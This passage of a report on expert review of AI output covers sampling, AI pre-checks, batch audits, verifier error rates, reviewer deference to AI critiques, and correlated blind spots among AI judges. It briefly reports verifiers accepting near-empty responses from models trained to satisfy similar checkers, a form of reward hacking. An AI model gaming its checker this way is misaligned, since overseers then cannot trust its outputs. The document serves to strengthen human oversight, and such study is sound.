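At $100 an hour, the single pull request costs $1,175 to review and the ten cost $1,400. Splitting takes 19% more time, so reviewers would have to find over 19% more errors to lower the cost per error. Baum and colleagues' result makes that plausible for a change this long, but di Biase and colleagues' experiment gives no support for it. The extra time may be overestimated, since reviewers in that experiment took no longer on two pull requests than on one.

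The comparison changes if the agent makes a bad design decision early on. Suppose the mistake is in lines 401 to 600 and fixing it means rewriting everything from line 401. If the agent waits for approval after each small pull request, the reviewer catches the mistake in the third one and only has to review that one again, for a total of 15.25 hours. A reviewer who reads the whole large change before sending it back must then review 1,600 rewritten lines, for a total of 20 hours.

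A reviewer who stops at the mistake and immediately returns the large change needs only 13 hours, less than with ten pull requests. But this saves time only if the reviewer reaches the faulty decision early. Review tools may not show files in the order in which the design makes sense, and a reviewer who starts with the last part built may read for hours before finding the mistake.

The single pull request is also unlikely to get its full review time. A reviewer with only two hours would have to read 1,000 lines an hour, five times Kemerer and Paulk's rate. With ten pull requests, the same two hours would cover one properly, and the team could see that the other nine were unreviewed.

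Small pull requests still need the final check. If the second pull request records delivery times in minutes and the seventh reads them as hours, each can look correct and pass its own tests. A test that runs the whole feature might expose the error, but someone has to think to write it.

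## Saving expert time with sampling, AI pre-checks and escalation

When AI systems produce more than people can read, an organiser has to choose what to have reviewed. Reviewers can read the most informative solutions, a random sample that represents the rest, or the cases an AI verifier has flagged. Each choice leaves some material unread, so the organiser also needs to estimate the errors in it.

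### Showing people the most persuasive mistakes

For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions the labellers saw. They were training a process reward model, an AI verifier that scores each step, and the selection worked like this:

1. The solution-writing model produces many solutions to each problem.
2. An answer key identifies those with a wrong final answer.
3. The current best reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring ones go to the labellers.
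4. From time to time, the researchers retrain the reward model on the new labels and repeat the process.

If a solution has a wrong answer but a high score, at least one step is wrong and the reward model failed to detect it. Labeling such a solution therefore corrects a known mistake in the reward model, while labeling an obviously bad one adds little.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The figure comes from a simulation, because repeating the human labelling with different selection rules would have cost too much. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers filled 80% of each training set with the most convincing solutions that had wrong answers, and 20% with the most convincing of the rest. Their large reward model labelled these sets in place of people.

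The factor of 2.6 is a saving in labels, not time. A persuasive solution probably takes longer to mark, since its first error is harder to see and may come later. If marking took twice as long, the time saving would shrink to a factor of 1.3. Retraining the small selecting model during the simulation brought no further gain and made the process unstable, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

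The method also needs an answer key, and it deliberately collects an unrepresentative set of solutions. The share of flawed solutions in that set is therefore not a valid estimate of how often the model goes wrong. To estimate that, people have to check a random sample.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Yang and colleagues needed more than 20,000 labelled proofs to train their ProofVerifier models, and their annotators took about six minutes to mark each test proof. For the training proofs, AI models did the labelling and people decided which batches of labels to trust. Proofs in a batch share a problem source, prompting method and AI author, because such proofs tend to go wrong in similar ways.

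1. Three AI models give five verdicts on each proof. DeepSeek-R1 gives three, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash give one each. The proof stays in only if all five agree.
2. People check a sample from a small pilot version of the batch in three rounds. The share they have checked rises from about 0.5% to 1% and then 2.5% of the batch, with a minimum of 30 proofs.
3. The AI verdicts have to match the human ones in at least 75% of cases in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.
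4. If the batch fails a round, the researchers discard all of it. If it passes, they generate the rest and keep the unanimous AI verdicts as labels.

Of 30 batches, 18 passed, and in those the AI verdicts matched the human ones 94.3% of the time on average. The other 12 failed even though they too contained only proofs on which all five verdicts agreed.

The audits took less than 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200, but their assumed rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs gives 1,045 hours for the 20,904 proofs in the final set. A fair comparison leaves out about 5,800 of these proofs because their labels needed little or no new reading. They are official solutions, graded student work with reworded copies, and deliberately worthless answers. Labelling the other 15,076 by hand would have taken about 750 hours at the assumed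 rate, or almost 1,600 at the rate Yang and colleagues measured when two people marked every proof, so the audits still cut the time at least sevenfold.

How bad could an accepted batch be? Suppose people check 30 proofs and agree with the AI verdict on 27, which just meets the 90% bar. The lower limit for the true agreement rate p, at 90% confidence, is the value at which a result this good would occur only one time in ten:

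$$\sum_{k=27}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{30-k} = 0.10$$

The solution is p = 0.791, as Yang and colleagues report. A batch with 21% of its labels wrong would therefore pass the last threshold about one time in ten.

That may be good enough for training data, because a model learns from thousands of labels and scattered mistakes do limited harm. The researchers measured the result on proofs that people had labelled separately, and their largest model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

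An agreement rate of 94.3% isn't good enough for one proof on which a lot depends, because it implies roughly 860 doubtful labels among the 15,076 without showing which they are. The rate also covers only proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. The researchers' test set included other proofs too, and on the full set GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a newer DeepSeek model were right only 70–75% of the time.

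### Drawing the sample

A single agreement rate can hide where an AI checker does worse. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 9,841 human labels to calibrate an AI annotator, which then labelled another 267,693 reasoning steps by type. Its agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.811 over all steps but 0.594 when every type counted equally, because it did worse on rare types. Performance may also depend on a step's position in the chain. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that an error detector for small models separated wrong steps from right ones less well in the last third of a chain than in the first.

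An organiser can handle this by sampling separately from each group that might behave differently. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a design for auditing an AI verifier that reviews each proof eight times. The researchers fix the verifier's instructions and outputs before anyone looks at a human label, so they can't adjust the verifier to suit the audit. They sample by subject and by how much the eight reviews agreed. A second annotator labels 180 responses, 30% of the sample, without seeing the first annotator's verdicts. The researchers then calculate how often people reject what the verifier accepted, and how often they accept what it rejected.

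If people check n accepted chains and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this rule to 400 comparisons that found no wrongly accepted answers, which gives an upper limit of 0.75%. Another AI model did the checking, so the limit holds only if that model would have detected an error. To establish an error rate below 1% with human readers who take 90 minutes per solution, an organiser needs 300 readings that find no errors, or 450 hours of work.

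### How well AI verifiers catch errors

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 AI verifiers on Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions. The best, GPT-5, caught about 79% of the wrong steps and accepted about 94% of the correct ones. (Both rates follow from the two averages the researchers report.) Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct.

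Their findings support giving the verifier in a pre-check more time to reason. Longer reasoning improved verdicts considerably, while taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts from a small model made hardly any difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, which is a reason to have a different model do the checking.

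The verifiers in *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, are newer, and so is the material: 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems, with expert verdicts.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
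| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These rates are probably lower than for ordinary proofs, because the researchers picked proofs on which an AI verifier had given inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 rightly rejected a proof, its explanation didn't match the experts' (last column). A human reviewer who followed that explanation would start in the wrong place.

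GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 cases it was too strict, treating conventional omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless choices of notation as errors.

The researchers also trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs not used in training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones.

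An organiser who mainly wants to keep rare good solutions can set the trade-off directly. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, fix the share of valid solutions that a filter may lose and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If a share p of all solutions is valid, the filter rejects a share r of the invalid ones and it loses a share f of the valid ones, then

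$$\text{human reviews per valid solution found} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them. Judging one specific objection turns out to be much easier than judging a whole proof. One model reads the whole solution, then its halves, then its quarters, and lists anything that might be wrong. Another model judges each suspected error 16 times, deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

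The table applies the formula to their results for the model gpt-oss-120b, assuming that one solution in ten is valid and that the filter rejects 5% of the valid ones.

| Filter | Reviews per valid solution, competition problems | Reviews per valid solution, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with specially trained judging model | 2.0 | 4.6 |

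Results would probably be somewhat worse on new material, since Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. The gain is also smaller on research problems, where reviewers most need it. But they deliberately used weak models. With stronger ones, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main results still held after the corrections.

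A pre-check is less safe when the chain comes from a model trained to satisfy a similar checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such training, cites an experiment in which Llama 3 70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

### What a false alarm costs

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding faulty steps in long raw reasoning. The tool turns a chain into a tree of intermediate results, compares each new step with what the model had already established, and flags steps that repeat earlier work, abandon a promising line or draw a conclusion that the earlier results don't support. Four researchers reviewed a sample of flagged steps with the surrounding text. They reached a decision on 176 flags and confirmed 110, or 63%.

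So a reviewer must examine 1.6 flags on average to find one real failure. At ten minutes per flag, the pace of Hard2Verify's first readers, that is 16 minutes per failure. The same annotators confirmed only 4 of 43 flags from a process reward model, or almost 11 flags and 108 minutes per failure. The study didn't record times, and steps in logic puzzles surely take less than ten minutes each, but the ratio of review time between the two tools is the same at any pace.

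The type of flag matters as well.

| What ARBOR flagged | Flags decided | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | 44 | 28 |
| Abandoning a line that could still succeed | 44 | 14 |
| Continuing to search after a correct answer | 43 | 33 |
| Unsupported conclusion or false check | 45 | 35 |

Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right could check only the flags in the last row, 78% of which were real. Li and colleagues found that abandoned lines of reasoning mostly waste computation and seldom make the answer wrong. Flags for abandoned lines also had the lowest confirmation rate of the four types, so switching them off would save time at little risk.

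ARBOR did this well partly because it used three kinds of puzzle and planning tasks, for which a program can calculate whether a solution is still reachable. No such program exists for open-ended proofs.

### Reviewers who rely on the critique

A flag usually comes with an explanation, and a persuasive explanation can mislead the person checking the flag. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of AI-written code. It caught more bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

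The contractors evidently rejected some of the critiques, since otherwise the invented bugs would have stayed in. But they seem to have found few bugs that the critic had missed, so a team like that misses most of the bugs the critic misses.

There is little direct evidence, even from later studies, on how readily people accept a wrong critique. In 11 cases in the ARBOR study, annotators couldn't decide from the text whether the model had been right to abandon a line of reasoning. After the researchers showed them the tool's verdict and the results behind it, they settled nine of the cases and agreed with the tool in seven. The tool may have been right, but without a group that saw a false verdict, nobody can tell whether the annotators learned from the tool or deferred to it. In the debate experiments described earlier, people's accuracy barely changed when they had a single AI adviser,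 which is a reason not to assume that advice helps.

An organiser can use planted items to measure deference as well as attention. If some flags are invented, with explanations as fluent as the real ones, the share a reviewer confirms shows how much that person relies on the tool. Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the critique also helps, but it loses some of the time saved because they must first read the chain unaided.

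### A budget for 1,000 chains

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 proofs, 300 of them flawed. An AI verifier with the same error rates as the eight-run verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* checks them all, and a person reviews the ones it rejects. The person takes 90 minutes per proof, misses a quarter of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one. The number of flawed proofs and the human error rates are assumptions.

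The verifier flags 255 of the 300 flawed proofs and 144 of the 700 sound ones, 399 in all. It passes the other 601, of which 45 are flawed. The reviewer spends 599 hours on the flagged proofs and misses the flaws in 64 of them. People then read a random 120 of the 601 proofs the verifier passed, which takes 180 hours. About nine of these are flawed, and the readers catch seven.

| Procedure | Reviewer-hours | Flawed proofs accepted |
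|---|---|---|
| One person reads every proof | 1,500 | 75 |
| AI pre-check, one reader for flagged proofs | 599 | 109 |
| The same, plus an audit of 120 passed proofs | 779 | 102 |
| The same, plus a second reader for flagged proofs that the first reader cleared | 1,091 | 54 |

The pre-check and audit together halve the hours, but the organisation accepts more flawed proofs than if people had read everything. Most of the remaining errors are ones that the AI verifier flagged and the human reviewer then overlooked, so it is efficient to have a second reader check only the 208 flagged proofs that the first reader cleared. The second reader catches 48 flawed proofs, at 6.5 hours for each one caught. The full procedure takes 27% less time than reading every proof once and misses fewer errors.

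The audit is a slow way to find errors, at about 26 hours each, but its purpose is to show how far the organisation can trust the pre-check. Readers found seven errors in 120 proofs, which suggests they would find about 35 in all 601, although with a sample this small the figure could plausibly be between 14 and 70. Correcting for the quarter of errors that readers miss raises the estimate to about 47, close to the true 45.

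The organisation should decide before the audit what result would make it read the rest of the passed proofs. If the limit were three errors, this audit would exceed it, and reading the other 481 proofs would take another 722 hours. The organisation would then have saved no time compared with reading everything once, but it would have learned that this verifier isn't good enough for its proofs.

With Claude Opus 4.8's rates, the verifier would flag only 139 proofs and the reviewer would need 208 hours, but the verifier would miss 215 flawed proofs before any audit. The 85% catch rate in the main example is also uncertain because it comes from a test on 94 proofs.

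### Shared blind spots

Running a second AI verifier on the 601 passed proofs could improve this budget, but verifiers tend to miss the same errors. If the second verifier also caught 85% of flawed proofs and its misses were independent of the first verifier's, only 7 of the 45 flawed proofs would remain. With shared misses, the number would probably be higher.

In the eight-run verifier, for example, the other seven runs also missed most of the errors that one run missed. A single run rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs, so eight independent runs would together have missed fewer than one in 100,000. The actual eight runs together missed 15%.

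Switching to a model from another company doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two AI answers was better. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two verifiers each miss a share m of flawed proofs and their misses have correlation ρ, then

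$$\Pr[\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}] = m + \rho\,(1-m)$$

With m = 0.15 and ρ = 0.56, this is 63%. The additional verifier would miss 28 of the 45 flawed proofs, four times the estimate for independent verifiers. The correlation may be different for proofs than for the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues used, but the eight-run verifier's results suggest that it isn't small.

For the same reason, unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be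 reasonable readings. The best single model still did about as well as the whole panel or better.

People can also miss the same mistakes as the AI checkers, and this undermines the budget most because the audit depends on human readers. Nie and colleagues report a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro all missed it before OSVerify found it. If the 12 rounds had been independent, each with only a one-in-four chance of catching the mistake, all of them would have missed it about 3% of the time.

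Suppose the errors the AI verifier misses are also hard for people, who catch a quarter of them instead of three quarters. The audit of 120 proofs then finds about two errors instead of seven. An organiser who still assumes that people miss 25% of these errors would estimate that 15 of the passed proofs are flawed, when the true number is 45. Two errors would also fall below the limit of three, so nobody would read the rest.

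Planted errors can reveal this problem if the organiser chooses ones that the AI verifier has already missed, because the audit needs the readers' miss rate on those errors. The organiser could try using a mix of strong and weak language models to find the errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok.

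Checking a statement numerically may work better than getting another opinion on it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested statements that AI systems had translated into formal language, the kind a statement audit examines, by checking them numerically and by asking a language model whether the meaning matched. The language model missed many of the defects that the numerical check found. In one collection, experts confirmed 8 of the numerical check's 12 flags, and the other 4 came from mistakes in connecting the checker to that project's data.
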